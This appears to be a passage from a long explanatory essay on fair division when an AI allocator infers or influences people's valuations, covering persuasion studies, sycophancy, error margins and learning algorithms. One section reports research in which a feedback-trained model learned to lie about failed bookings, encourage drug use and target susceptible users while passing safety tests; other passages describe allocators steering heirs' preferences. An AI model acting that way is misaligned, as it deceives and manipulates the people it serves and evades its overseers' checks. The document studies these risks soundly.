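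If goods are divided by people's initial valuations, nothing the allocator says afterwards can change the figures it uses. But those figures also leave out any later change of mind, including those people have good reasons for. Suppose Ana gets the piano and the painting, worth 60 of her original points, and then learns to drive and comes to value the car at 60 and her own share at 30. If the family redivides the heirlooms every year by her original figures, she will never have a claim to the car. An allocator that also needs her signature has a reason to talk her out of driving. And if she used the same AI assistant for years before the inheritance, it may have influenced even her original valuation.

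Carroll and colleagues use what people would want without the AI as a baseline. The corresponding test of a division uses the valuation Ana would have had if the allocator had never spoken to her. That valuation reflects her driving lessons but not the allocator's sales talk, and nobody can observe it. The test also assumes that the allocator can behave neutrally, even though it has to describe the goods in some words and in some order. And if the allocator teaches Ana something useful, the test ignores what she learned.

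The most cautious option is to require that Ana envy nobody under any valuation she might come to hold. If the AI can lead her to any valuation, no division that gives Ben something passes, because she could come to value only what he has. This is the reverse of the any-allocation proof. Requiring a division to pass under both her initial and her current valuation is more practical. Giving Ana only the tools would then fail, while giving her the piano and the painting would pass unless the AI had talked her out of wanting them.

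### How far AI systems move people

How much these possibilities matter depends on how easily AI systems change people's minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the main design, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in a text chat with an AI system or a human persuader, and rated it again. The median chat lasted 14 minutes. The researchers compared the change in ratings with that of a control group that chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

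The AI systems moved people by about 14 points, compared with 4.7 for ordinary online workers, 6.9 for professional canvassers, and 8.3 for elite competitive debaters, who had prepared for hours and could earn bonuses. The debaters did not improve significantly after eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them. The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds, while the AI's averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' length and speed, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared.

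The advantage seems to come from the number of claims. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the restricted one about 12. Across all groups, the number of claims predicted the change in opinion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants could hardly tell which persuaders made more false claims, since a persuader's share of false claims was almost uncorrelated with participants' feeling that the persuader had made things up.

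In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that used to raise money for the charity. The AI raised donations by 21.3 pence per person and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. But five to ten months after the earlier experiments, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among the people the researchers reached again. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, they could detect no effect on a new decision to donate. If Ana's 40-point shift faded in the same proportion as the opinions did, she would keep about 6 points of it, which is why the tools are worth 16 in the table.

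Attempts to influence people can move them in the opposite direction. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), 336 participants discussed American defence spending with a chatbot that gave everyone the same facts but framed them in either pacifist or fiscally conservative terms. Participants moved towards the chatbot's position when the frame matched their values and away from it when it did not. An allocator would therefore need to know something about Ana's values to predict how a conversation would change her valuation.

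Ordinary advice from a chatbot may also make people's choices more alike, even if the chatbot tends to agree with each user. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) tested the effect of chatbot advice on 1,500 participants across 30 kinds of decision, such as investing, giving money away and forecasting the stock market. The chatbot offered 63% more arguments for users' initial leanings than against them, but talking to it brought the choices of people with opposite leanings closer together by 0.22 standard deviations. Only 10% of the 249 experts surveyed had predicted an effect that large in that direction. Conlon and Schwardmann think the useful information in the advice outweighed the flattery. A version instructed to be more sycophantic had a weaker effect, but it did not drive people apart compared with no chat.

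Bringing people's valuations closer together can make it harder to divide goods without envy, because envy-free divisions depend on differences in taste. Suppose advice moved both Ana and Ben to the average of their two valuations, which is 30 for the piano, 27.5 for the car, 17.5 for the painting and 25 for the tools. These figures can't be split into two piles of 50, so one heir would envy the other under every division. An allocator that aims for envy-freeness therefore has an incentive to make the heirs' tastes diverge.

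### Opinions, choices and valuations

None of these experiments measured a valuation of the kind that fair division uses. Fourteen points of agreement with a policy are not equivalent to fourteen of the hundred points Ana spreads over the heirlooms, since she could come to think much more highly of woodwork and still rank the tools last. The donations come closer, because participants gave up money, but they show how people divided one pound between themselves and a charity, not what they thought of one another's shares.

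In the most relevant experiment, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro's *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), 2,012 regular ebook readers each chose an ebook to receive from a large catalogue. The researchers secretly designated a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and others talked to one of five leading AI models.

| How participants chose | Share who picked a sponsored book |
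|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first | 26.8% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% |

Afterwards, participants could keep the book or take a dollar instead. Between 30% and 39% kept it, with no significant differences between the groups. Salvi and colleagues conclude that people who had been steered valued their books at least as much as those who had chosen freely.

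That finding has two possible explanations. The chatbot may have made the reader like a randomly chosen book as much as one she would have found herself, which is the kind of shift in valuation an allocator would need. Or the catalogue may have held many books that each reader would have liked equally well, and the chatbot merely pointed to one of them. We can't tell which is right from the experiment, because participants did not report how much they valued the books they passed over. An allocator dividing an inheritance of four items has less room to influence Ana, who strongly prefers the piano to the tools.

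*A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) shows that choice rates can be a misleading measure of how much a cue is worth, although its shoppers were AI agents and not people. When two products cost the same, the agent chose the one with strong evidence of popularity in all 144 trials. It also chose a product with a neutral factual sentence attached almost every time. When the researchers raised the price, the agent gave up the product with the neutral sentence at a premium of about 2%, but stayed with the popular one up to about 13%. A cue that decides every choice between equals might therefore be worth very few points, not enough to move Ana from 10 to 50.

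Measuring the shift directly would not be hard. Participants could divide 100 points among real items, talk to an allocator that gains from a lopsided division, and divide the points again a day later and a few months later. Researchers could offer them swaps of shares each time to check that the points reflected what they wanted.

### Systems trained to please

The chatbots in Carroll and colleagues' models manipulated people without being told to. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) looked for the same effect in a real language model. They took a small model that its developer had trained to behave safely, then repeatedly let it talk to simulated users and trained it on their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Within a few rounds, it had learned to lie that a failed booking had gone through and to encourage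 users to take drugs when they wanted encouragement.

In one set of conversations, simulated users asked whether to try something harmful, and later gave better ratings if they had tried it and enjoyed it. The model learned to raise its score by leaving out the drawbacks, so that more users tried it and later approved. Similarly, an allocator might give Ana the tools, teach her to like them and count her as satisfied.

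When only 2% of users were susceptible to manipulation, the model also learned to identify them from hints in their backgrounds and target them, while behaving properly with everybody else. Adding safety training did little to stop this, though it improved the model's results on safety tests. Using another AI model to screen out bad conversations worked somewhat better but sometimes left subtler manipulation behind. The users in these experiments were themselves language models, and Williams and colleagues admit that some of the set-ups are unrealistic. The experiments show that such training can produce manipulation if some people reward it, but not how many people do.

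Training on real ratings produced similar, though less dramatic, results. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, trained models on ratings from 1,500 people and, two years later, had 530 of them talk to the models without knowing which was which. The participants preferred the trained models to the original one. The trained models were also more flattering, more long-winded and more inclined to seek a relationship with the user. Kirk and colleagues did not test whether the models changed what participants wanted. In Conlon and Schwardmann's study, however, participants found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable.

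The largest body of evidence comes from everyday use. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, uses an automated, privacy-preserving method to examine 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. The researchers looked for conversations that could lead users to false beliefs, to value judgements that were not really their own, or to actions at odds with their values. The most common severe problem was a serious risk of false beliefs, which appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Moderate and severe cases were more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and users gave such cases a thumbs-up more often than average. Some users who sent messages written by the AI later regretted it, with remarks such as "it wasn't me".

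Sharma and colleagues could mostly measure only the potential for harm, because they did not see what users did next. Still, if people approve of conversations in which they hand over their judgement, an allocator trained on heirs' ratings would learn little from them about whether it had influenced the heirs too much.

### Informing and teaching

An obvious objection is that giving people useful information also changes their valuations. When the allocator tells Ben that a sought-after artist painted the picture, he raises his valuation of it from 15 points to 50. This 35-point shift is almost as large as the 40 points it would take to make Ana content with the tools, yet no one would call it manipulation. If any influence by the allocator invalidated a valuation, the allocator would have to withhold this information from Ben.

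Carroll and colleagues accept the point and add the example of Diana, who is lying tired on the sofa and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her into exercising. After it does, she is full of energy and glad of the nudges. Her rewards are the same as Bob's, 10 and −100 before the AI's influence and −100 and 100 after it. Most people would readily condemn the influence in Bob's case, which involves conspiracy theories, but would hesitate to condemn the trainer, so no rule based only on the rewards can give the right answer in both cases.

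The same is true of envy tests. Ana's valuation might move from 40, 30, 20 and 10 to 20, 20, 10 and 50 because the AI taught her woodwork for a month and she loved it. Or it might move because the AI told her, in three dozen claims she had no time to check, that she would never forgive herself for losing her grandfather's tools. Her points and her share are the same in both cases, so any test that uses only valuations and shares must give the same result in both. We can distinguish teaching from steering only by looking at how her valuation changed.

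Requiring an allocator to be truthful would still permit too much influence, because the allocator could steer people by choosing which accurate statements to make. Conlon and Schwardmann's chatbot, for instance, was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it favoured the user's initial leaning. People would also find it hard to check whether the allocator was being truthful, given how badly Hackenburg and colleagues' participants recognised false claims.

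### Consent beforehand and endorsement afterwards

*Prior consent* seems more promising. If Diana hired the trainer to get her off the sofa on days when she doesn't feel like it, her earlier self authorised the nudges. Likewise, Ana might ask for a course in woodwork before she fills in her form. Carroll and colleagues describe a harder case, in which Alice asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food and later tells it to forget that and order a burger. Both her original consent and her later withdrawal of it are real.

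In practice, consent often means a warning that people accept and then disregard. In Salvi and colleagues' study, participants who knew that the chatbot would promote some books, and saw labels on them, still chose a sponsored book 55.5% of the time, which was not statistically significantly different from the unwarned group. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), participants whose AI adviser used personal context about them said that they felt more influenced by it. Recognising this did not seem to help them resist the influence, and their opinion of the AI did not change. Someone who agrees to be influenced may therefore be influenced more than she expects.

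An allocator also cannot presume consent. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 18% of respondents objected to AI that argues for a position and tries to influence users, many of them because they wanted it to "leave the decision to the human". The other 82% did not necessarily approve. For Ana's consent to be meaningful, she would have to know about the allocator's interest in the result. She might agree to hear about the tools, but refuse if she knew that the firm earns £200 for each item she does without.

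*Later endorsement* has the same weakness as the test by final valuation, because the influence can itself produce the endorsement. An endorsement produced that way cannot justify the influence. Bob the conspiracy theorist is glad that somebody showed him what he takes to be the truth. Alice's assistant might soothe her worries about her health until she is perfectly happy with her diet, and she would then endorse what it had done.

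Endorsement means more if the person first learns how the influence worked, as in Colburn's test for adapted preferences. Salvi and colleagues came close to running this test. After participants had chosen between the book and the dollar, the researchers told them which books were sponsored and let them choose again. In the three groups where the chatbot had tried to persuade, the share choosing the book fell by about 5 percentage points from a starting level of 30% to 39%, or roughly one in seven of those who had first chosen it. The rest kept the book, and an allocator could fairly count their valuations as their own, at least on that day.

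The drop was as large in the warned group as in the unwarned ones, so the warning had not prepared people for what they found out. A dollar is also a small stake, and giving up a cheap ebook is easier than reopening the division of an estate. If Ana learns about the commission a year later, the piano may already be sold.

### Limits on how much an allocator may change

Another approach limits the amount of influence without judging its quality. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes *bounded influence*, which compares a person's expected preferences under the AI system with those under a baseline policy. The system may not push the two apart by more than a fixed budget over the whole period or a set maximum in any single step. With a budget of 10 points for each heir, the allocator could make six divisions of the inheritance meet the envy-free standard instead of three. The six include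 the division that leaves Ana only the piano, but not the one that leaves her only the tools.

The limit would reduce the harm from a dishonest allocator, but it would also stop an honest one from telling Ben about the artist, because that news shifts his valuations by 35 points. *Constructive Alignment* treats preference change as natural and focuses mainly on the risk of large or rapid shifts that the system itself drives, especially if they leave the person worse off. But exempting Ben's 35-point shift as information would still require someone to distinguish informing from steering. The limit also needs a baseline, and *Constructive Alignment* acknowledges that the right one depends on culture and on the person's stage of development.

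Having different parties advise the heirs and divide the goods avoids some of these difficulties. The heirs could learn about the goods from someone with no stake in who gets what, and write down their valuations before the allocator makes any proposal. Ben would still hear about the artist, and Ana could still take up woodwork, but the allocator could not tailor its advice to a division it had already chosen. People who use one AI assistant for everything may find this separation hard to arrange.

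When the same system both advises and divides, an auditor can check it in a way that would be impossible with a human agent. The auditor runs the system twice with the same account of Ana, once with the tools in her proposed share and once with them in Ben's, and compares what it tells her about them. Facts about the tools should be the same in both runs. If the system praises the tools only when they are going to her, the praise depends on the division rather than the tools, and her new 50 points should not count in the division's favour. The check would miss a system that praises the tools to everyone, whoever is due to receive them, and it works only if the firm gives the auditor access.

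## How errors in inferred valuations weaken the guarantee

An AI system that doesn't influence people's wants still has to infer them, and some of its estimates will be wrong. The margin by which Ana appears to prefer her own share to anyone else's determines how large the errors can be before an apparently envy-free division leaves her envious.

### The margin rule

Write wᵢ for the valuation the system infers for person i, and vᵢ for the true one. The *error bound* ε is the largest gap between the two for any single item. Person i's own share is then worth at least its inferred value minus ε for each item in it, and person j's share is worth to her at most its inferred value plus ε for each item. Subtracting one from the other gives

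vᵢ(Aᵢ) − vᵢ(Aⱼ) ≥ wᵢ(Aᵢ) − wᵢ(Aⱼ) − ε(|Aᵢ| + |Aⱼ|),

where |Aᵢ| is the number of items in Aᵢ. So a margin can shrink by at most ε times the number of items in the two shares.

Suppose the system infers that Ana values the piano at 40, the car at 30, the painting at 20 and the tools at 10, and gives her the piano and the painting. Her inferred margin is 20, and errors on all four items can reduce it, so she cannot envy Ben as long as each error is at most 5. Ben's inferred margin is 30, so he cannot envy Ana as long as each error is at most 7.5. If errors can be as large as 10, then in the worst case Ana's true values are 30, 40, 10 and 20. Her share is then worth 40 to her and Ben's is worth 60, so she envies him by 20. If the same errors ran the other way, her true margin would be 60.

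When everyone's points add up to 100, the system cannot underrate some items without overrating others by the same total, which limits the damage if the shares contain different numbers of items. In the earlier example where Ana got only the piano, the system inferred that she valued it at 55 when the true figure was 40, so ε was 15. The general rule allows her margin to fall by up to 60 points over the four items. But with a fixed total, Ben's three items could gain only the 15 points the piano lost, so Ana's margin could fall by at most 30, which it did, from 10 to −20.

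Proportionality is less sensitive to errors than envy-freeness when each person's total value is fixed. Her target, 1/n of that total, stays the same, so only errors about her own items matter, and they can reduce the value of her share by at most ε|Aᵢ|. If ten people hold ten items each, errors can reduce the value of a person's share by up to 10ε and her margin over any other person by up to 20ε.

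### Choosing a division with room for error

When inferred valuations are known to be rough, an allocator can prefer divisions that are envy-free by a wide margin. The inheritance has three envy-free divisions, and each gives two items to each heir.

| Ana's share | Ana's margin | Ben's margin | Largest ε that cannot cause envy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piano and car | 40 | 10 | 2.5 |
| Piano and painting | 20 | 30 | 5 |
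| Car and painting | 0 | 20 | 0 |

If ε is more than 5, the system cannot be sure that any division is envy-free.

Money makes it easier to widen the margins, because the allocator can adjust it by small amounts. Peters, Procaccia and Zhu, in *Robust Rent Division*, study housemates who share a rent and get one room each. A housemate's benefit from a room is its value to her minus its rent, and a division is envy-free if nobody would benefit more from another room at its rent. Spliddit picks the envy-free rents that make the smallest benefit as large as possible. Peters and colleagues instead propose *lexislack*, which makes the smallest margin as large as possible, then the second smallest, and so on.

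In their example, Alice, Bob and Charlie share a rent of $1,000. Alice values the three rooms at $300, $400 and $300, Bob at $300, $700 and $0, and Charlie at $300, $100 and $600. Both rules give Alice the first room, Bob the second and Charlie the third.

| | Rent under Spliddit's rule | Benefit | Margin | Rent under lexislack | Benefit | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | $100 | $200 | $300 | $200 | $100 | $150 |
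| Bob | $500 | $200 | $0 | $450 | $250 | $150 |
| Charlie | $400 | $200 | $0 | $350 | $250 | $150 |

If Bob moves in, finds a defect and now values his room at only $600, he envies Alice under Spliddit's rents but not under lexislack's. This protection doubles Alice's rent and halves her benefit, although her own valuation was never in doubt.

Peters and colleagues prove that a housemate stays free of envy if the errors in her valuation, summed over all rooms, do not exceed her margin. Bob's single error of $100 is within his margin of $150. By the margin rule, he would also stay free of envy if no room were off by more than $75, half his margin, because each comparison involves two rooms. If two housemates value every room identically, neither can have a positive margin over the other, and lexislack then widens the margins of the other housemates.

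The researchers took 1,000 real cases from Spliddit and changed the valuations at random, by up to 9% in one version. Lexislack kept the division envy-free much more often than Spliddit's rule did. It did about as well as two more elaborate methods, which simulate many possible valuations and choose the division that performs best across them. Those methods did worse on fresh simulations or a different pattern of errors, while lexislack held up. The errors were artificial, so the test does not show how often real housemates change their minds after moving in. Anyone can compare the two rules on their own figures with *Fair rent division*, a free web page from pref.tools.

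### From four items to a hundred

With many indivisible items and no money, an allocator can fall back on round-robin, letting the estimates choose for each person in turn. Dang, Halpern and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Division Under Inaccurate Preferences*, prove that nobody's true envy can then exceed

2ε⌈m/n⌉ + b,

where m is the number of items, n the number of people, b the most that any item can be worth to anyone, and ⌈m/n⌉ is m/n rounded up.

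The proof extends the margin rule. Round-robin is EF1 under the estimated valuations, so Ana's estimated value for her own share is at least her estimated value for Ben's share without some item g. Each share has at most ⌈m/n⌉ items. Ana's true value for her own share can be lower than the estimate by up to ε per item, and her true value for Ben's share without g can be higher by up to ε per item, so these errors add at most 2ε⌈m/n⌉ to her envy. Putting g back adds at most b.

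No deterministic method that hands out every item can guarantee envy below 2εm/n. Suppose every estimate is exactly ½. However the method divides the items, the two largest shares together hold at least 2m/n of them. Consistent with the estimates, the person with the second-largest share could truly value each item in the largest share at ½ + ε and each item in their own at ½ − ε. That person's envy is then at least ε for each item in the two shares, or at least 2εm/n in total.

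With 100 items, two people, b = 1 and ε = 0.05, round-robin keeps envy to at most 6, and no such method can guarantee less than 5. Round-robin can leave envy of up to 1 even with exact valuations, and errors can add the other 5. If the items are worth half a point each on average, the total is 50, and envy of 6 means holding 22 against the other person's 28. Errors of a tenth of an item's average value can therefore leave someone with 44% of the total. Adding more items does not shrink the possible error relative to the total value, because both grow with the number of items.

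The lower bound depends on estimates that reveal no difference in taste between people. When tastes differ, margins also grow with the number of items, and Dang and colleagues give two results for valuations drawn at random. The first assumes that every person's value for every item is an independent draw from the same continuous distribution, and that the errors are also independent draws, of any size. The allocator gives each item to the person with the highest estimate. If there are enough items per person, the probability that the division is envy-free by the true valuations approaches 1 as the number of items grows. This is because the person with the highest estimate tends to have a higher true value too, and even a slight tendency adds up over many items.

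The second result allows people's values for the same item to be related, as they are when everyone likes the piano, and it allows for the worst possible pattern of errors. But it requires that the errors be smaller than a threshold that depends on how far tastes differ, that values be independent from one item to the next, and that no two people's valuations be the same up to scale. The allocator chooses each person's chance of getting each item so that everyone has a wide margin on average, then assigns the items by lottery. The probability of envy shrinks exponentially with the number of items. The margin rule explains the threshold. The margin and the possible loss both grow in proportion to the number of items, so the guarantee depends on how the margin per item compares with ε.

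Neither result helps with dividing four heirlooms, but both are more relevant to a charity distributing thousands of donated items, as long as the recipients want different things.

### Errors that cancel and errors that add up

The margin rule assumes that every error goes against the person. If the system's errors are independent, and each is as likely to be too high as too low, they largely cancel. With 100 items and an error of 0.05 on each, the combined error in Ana's margin is typically about 0.05 × √100 = 0.5, rather than the worst-case 5.

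However, an allocator gives Ana the items it thinks she wants, including those it has overrated. Suppose two clocks are each worth 50 points to Ana, and the system's estimate for each is equally likely to be 45 or 55. It gives her the clock with the higher estimate and gives Ben the other. Half the time the estimates differ, and the system calculates that Ana prefers her clock to Ben's by 10 points when she values them equally. Independent errors therefore cancel less in the division the allocator chooses than in one chosen before the estimates were made.

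Systematic errors can add up without cancelling out. If the system overrates every indoor item for Ana by 0.05, underrates every garden tool by the same amount, and gives her the fifty indoor items, her true margin is 5 points lower than the system estimates. Asking the same kind of question again would repeat the error.

Some patterns of error do not weaken the guarantee. Doubling all of Ana's figures changes none of her comparisons. If the system underrates every item for her by the same number of points, round-robin cancels the error because her share and Ben's have the same number of items, give or take one. Dang and colleagues prove that their bound does not depend on such a shift. But in a division that gave Ana one item and Ben three, a shift of 10 points per item would change the difference between her values for the two shares by 20 points.

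### What it costs to ask

A system can reduce independent errors by asking people more questions. Putting exact numbers on a hundred items is tiring, so Dang and colleagues consider asking people which of two items they like more. They use the standard Bradley–Terry–Luce model, in which people answer less consistently the closer two items are in value. The system picks each pair of items with probability p and asks about each chosen pair K times. It then estimates the values that best explain the answers and uses these estimates to run round-robin.

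The answers reveal only the differences between items, not how much a person values the items on average. Because round-robin makes the shares nearly equal in size, the missing average is a harmless shift. The envy due to errors is then at most of order

√(m log m / (n²pK)),

so asking four times as many questions about each pair halves it. The result assumes more items than people, values between 0 and 1, and a p of at least the order of log m / m. It also holds only with high probability. Dang and colleagues state this bound without the extra b that comes from round-robin itself, but the b belongs there. Two people who want three items equally cannot split them without envy, however many questions they answer.

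Li, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Envy-Free Allocation of Indivisible Goods via Noisy Queries*, ask how many questions it takes to find a division with no envy at all. They consider two people whose values for each of m items lie between 0 and 1. A query about an item returns a reading of each person's value with an independent, normally distributed error. Let Δ be the smaller of the two people's margins in the best possible division. The number of queries needed then grows as

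m^2.5 / Δ²,

apart from logarithmic factors. Halving Δ quadruples the number of queries. With 10,000 items, ignoring constants and logarithms, a Δ of 2,000 requires 2,500 queries and a Δ of 1,000 requires 10,000.

If there are at least as many queries as items, the procedure reads every item equally often, averages the readings and gives an item to the first person if c times her average exceeds the second person's. The factor c balances the two margins. Without it, someone who values everything highly would get nearly everything. If there are fewer queries than items, the procedure reads a random selection and allocates the rest by tossing coins. The coin tosses create a random imbalance of roughly √m, which the margins from the items it read must outweigh.

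A simpler analysis gives m³/Δ², or a million queries in the second case instead of 10,000, because it assumes that all errors go the wrong way and so none cancel. Li, Ling and colleagues also prove that no other way of choosing queries can do substantially better, even if each query depends on earlier answers. For two people, the same results hold for proportionality.

The upper bound requires Δ to be at least m^¼ log² m. For 100 items that is about 67 points, out of a possible total of 100 for anyone, so the result does not cover small collections. The bound also requires errors to be independent. The researchers acknowledge that a person who answers the same question twice may repeat or adjust the first answer, so the second answer may add little information.

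Averaging numerical readings never removes the error completely, but simple questions with definite answers can restore the exact guarantee. *Complexity of Round-Robin Allocation with Potentially Noisy Queries* (Li, Manurangsi and colleagues, 2024) studies how many comparisons between items an allocator needs to run round-robin exactly as the people themselves would. The number must grow at least in proportion to nm + m log m. If each answer is wrong with some fixed probability, the allocator can repeat the question and go with the majority. It then gets the true picks, so round-robin is EF1 by the true valuations, with no ε.

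### Learning from a series of divisions

Some allocators divide goods every day and can learn from the results. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2024), in *Honor Among Bandits*, take the example of a food bank that sends each donation to one of several food pantries as it arrives. The food bank can learn how much a new pantry values a kind of food only by sending it some. Researchers call this a *bandit* problem, after slot machines whose payouts a gambler can learn only by playing.

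For each kind of food, the food bank sets every pantry's chance of getting the next donation. Procaccia and colleagues require these chances to be envy-free at every step, meaning that no pantry would prefer another's chances, given its true average values. Their algorithm handles T donations as follows:

1. It sends each of the first T^⅔ donations to a pantry at random, with equal chances. This is fair whatever the pantries want, because everyone's chances are the same.
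2. It estimates each pantry's average value for each kind of food, with an error range that narrows as one over the square root of the number of observations.
3. It finds the chances that produce the most total value while being envy-free under every valuation within the error ranges.
4. It uses those chances for all the remaining donations.

With high probability, no step violates envy-freeness. The total value lost is of order T^⅔, ignoring logarithmic factors, compared with an allocator that knew the true averages from the start and had to be just as fair. With a million donations, the first stage uses 10,000 of them.

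No algorithm can do much better, as a small example shows. One pantry values rice at 2 and beans at 3. Another values rice at 1 and beans at either 1 or 1.01. If the second pantry values them equally, the best fair plan gives it all the rice and gives the first pantry all the beans. If it values beans at 1.01, it would envy the first pantry under that plan, so a fair plan must give it some beans. To tell 1 from 1.01, the food bank has to send the second pantry about 10,000 lots of beans, each worth three times as much to the first pantry.

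Even if the algorithm gives every pantry a fair chance, bad luck may leave one envying another by about √T, or 1,000 over a million donations. No algorithm can rule this out. The figures also assume far more donations than many food banks handle. Procaccia and colleagues mention a set of 1,760 donations shared among 277 organisations over five months. Applying T^⅔ would give a first stage of about 146 donations, too few for each organisation to receive even one.

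Proportionality is easier to learn than envy-freeness. Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Improved Regret Bounds for Online Fair Division with Bandit Learning*, assume that each pantry's average values add up to the same total. An algorithm can then keep the chances proportional while losing only about √T, or 1,000 in the example, whereas the loss for envy-freeness stays at T^⅔, or 10,000. The margin rule suggests why. When the total is fixed, whether a pantry gets its proportional share depends only on its values for the food it gets, and the food bank learns those as it hands out the food. Envy also depends on the pantry's values for food that other pantries get.

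An allocator can also learn from complaints. In *Learning Fair Allocation of Indivisible Items from Limited Feedback*, Liu, Kempe and Micha (2026) consider research groups that share equipment. The algorithm starts with no information about the groups' valuations and proposes a new timetable each week. If the timetable is not EF1, one group reports that it envies another by more than EF1 allows. Simply giving the complaining group one of the envied group's slots can make the algorithm cycle through the same timetables.

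The algorithm keeps track of every set of valuations that fits all the complaints so far, picks one near the middle and proposes a timetable that would be EF1 under it. The next complaint shows that the chosen valuations were wrong and rules out a large part of the remaining sets. If valuations are additive, the number of weeks needed grows polynomially with the number of groups and items. If the algorithm is told that somebody has a valid complaint but not who, the number can grow exponentially with the number of groups.

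Liu and colleagues point out that the algorithm may stop at a timetable that is not EF1 if nobody complains. They find that acceptable in practice, but the guarantee then depends on people's willingness to object. Someone who has learned to expect little, or who cannot see what the others received, may never correct the system's estimate of her valuations.

### People the system knows less well

An AI system usually estimates some people's valuations more accurately than others'. Suppose Ben has used the system for years, so its estimates for him are within 2 points of the truth, while its estimates for Ana are only within 8. The margin rule then applies to each person using their own error bound.

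| Ana's share | Ana's smallest possible true margin | Ben's smallest possible true margin |
|---|---|---|
| Piano and painting | 20 − 32 = −12 | 30 − 8 = 22 |
| Piano and car | 40 − 32 = 8 | 10 − 8 = 2 |

By her own error bound, Ana could envy Ben by 12 points under the first division. If the firm that runs the system publishes only an average error of 5 points, that division seems safe for both heirs, because four items at 5 points each come to 20. The same thing can happen to a whole group whose values the system estimates badly. Its members get the same formal guarantee from the same procedure as everyone else, but the guarantee is less likely to hold for them.

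The allocator can compensate by giving wider margins to people whose valuations are less certain. The second division protects both heirs, but Ben again loses 10 points, and he may reasonably object to losing them because the system has less information about his sister.

Learning more about Ana would be fairer to him. If the errors about her are independent, they shrink with the square root of the number of observations, so reducing them from 8 points to 5 takes about two and a half times as many observations, and reducing them to 2 takes sixteen times as many. The food bank's first stage has an advantage here because it gives pantries equal chances, so the food bank learns about each one at a similar rate. But if the system's errors come from assuming that Ana resembles other people, more observations of those people won't help.

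When a participant in the division is a group, Li, Ling and colleagues suggest that a system could estimate the group's valuation by asking randomly chosen members. They note that the division is then fair only to the group on average. Even an accurate average can be a poor guide to what any one member wants.

With two people, the system can avoid inferring Ana's valuation. It can divide the items into two piles on Ben's behalf, using its more accurate figures for him, and let Ana choose. One pile is the piano and the car, which it estimates are worth 45 to Ben, and the other is the painting and the tools, worth 55. Because Ana chooses, she envies nobody, whatever her valuation is. If she takes the piano and the car, Ben does not envy her either, since his estimated margin of 10 is larger than the 8 points by which the system could be wrong about it. The remaining risk falls on Ben, whose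 share could be worth as little as 41 to him if Ana takes the other pile.

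## When an AI works out what people want, or bargains for them

Letting Ana choose between two piles works for two heirs and a few items. With more people or goods, the allocator usually needs to know what everyone wants, and few people will write out a complete valuation. An AI system can try to learn what they want by watching what they do or talking to them. It can also make deals for them based on what it learned in a short conversation.

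### Behaviour as evidence

Recommender systems, the programs that choose which posts, films or products a website shows each visitor, learn mainly from behaviour. They record what a visitor clicks on and how long she stays, and their designers assume that she does more of what she values more. Economists call the wants that choices imply *revealed preferences*, and the wants that people describe when asked *stated preferences*.

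Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, describe a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of crisps. Her host may conclude that she loves them and refill the bowl, when she was hoping somebody would take it away. If she had eaten a bowl of salad, refilling it would probably have been right.

Kleinberg and colleagues turn this into a model of someone scrolling through a feed. An impulsive part of her moves on to the next item whenever the current one appeals to it, which happens with probability p. Otherwise a reflective part decides whether to go on. After each item, the reflective part still wants more with probability q, and once it has had enough, it gets no value from further items. Kleinberg and colleagues treat the reflective part's preferences as her real ones.

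On average she sees 1/(1 − q) items before she has had enough, and then p/(1 − p) more that she can't resist. Suppose each item she wants is worth 2 to her, and every item, wanted or not, takes up time worth 1 to her.

| Feed | p | q | Items she wants | Items from impulse alone | Session length | Net value to her |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0 | 0.9 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Harder to resist | 0.9 | 0.9 | 10 | 9 | 19 | 1 |
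| More interesting | 0 | 0.95 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Hardest to resist | 0.95 | 0.9 | 10 | 19 | 29 | −9 |

The second and third feeds hold her for almost the same time, but the third is worth twenty times as much to her. A platform that measures only the length of her visits cannot tell them apart. Opening the last feed and reading until she had had enough would leave her worse off, so she stays away. A platform that kept making its feed harder to resist would therefore record longer and longer visits until she quit. The platform in the model is designed only to make its users happy, so the problem comes from how it interprets their behaviour rather than from a profit motive.

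*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) provides evidence of such a gap on Twitter. It compares the platform's engagement-based ranking with a reverse-chronological feed. The ranking showed people more emotional posts and more hostility towards their political opponents, and users said this made them feel worse about the other side. Users did not prefer the political posts it picked. Ranking by stated preferences reduced the angry and partisan material, but it may also have shown people more of what they already agreed with.

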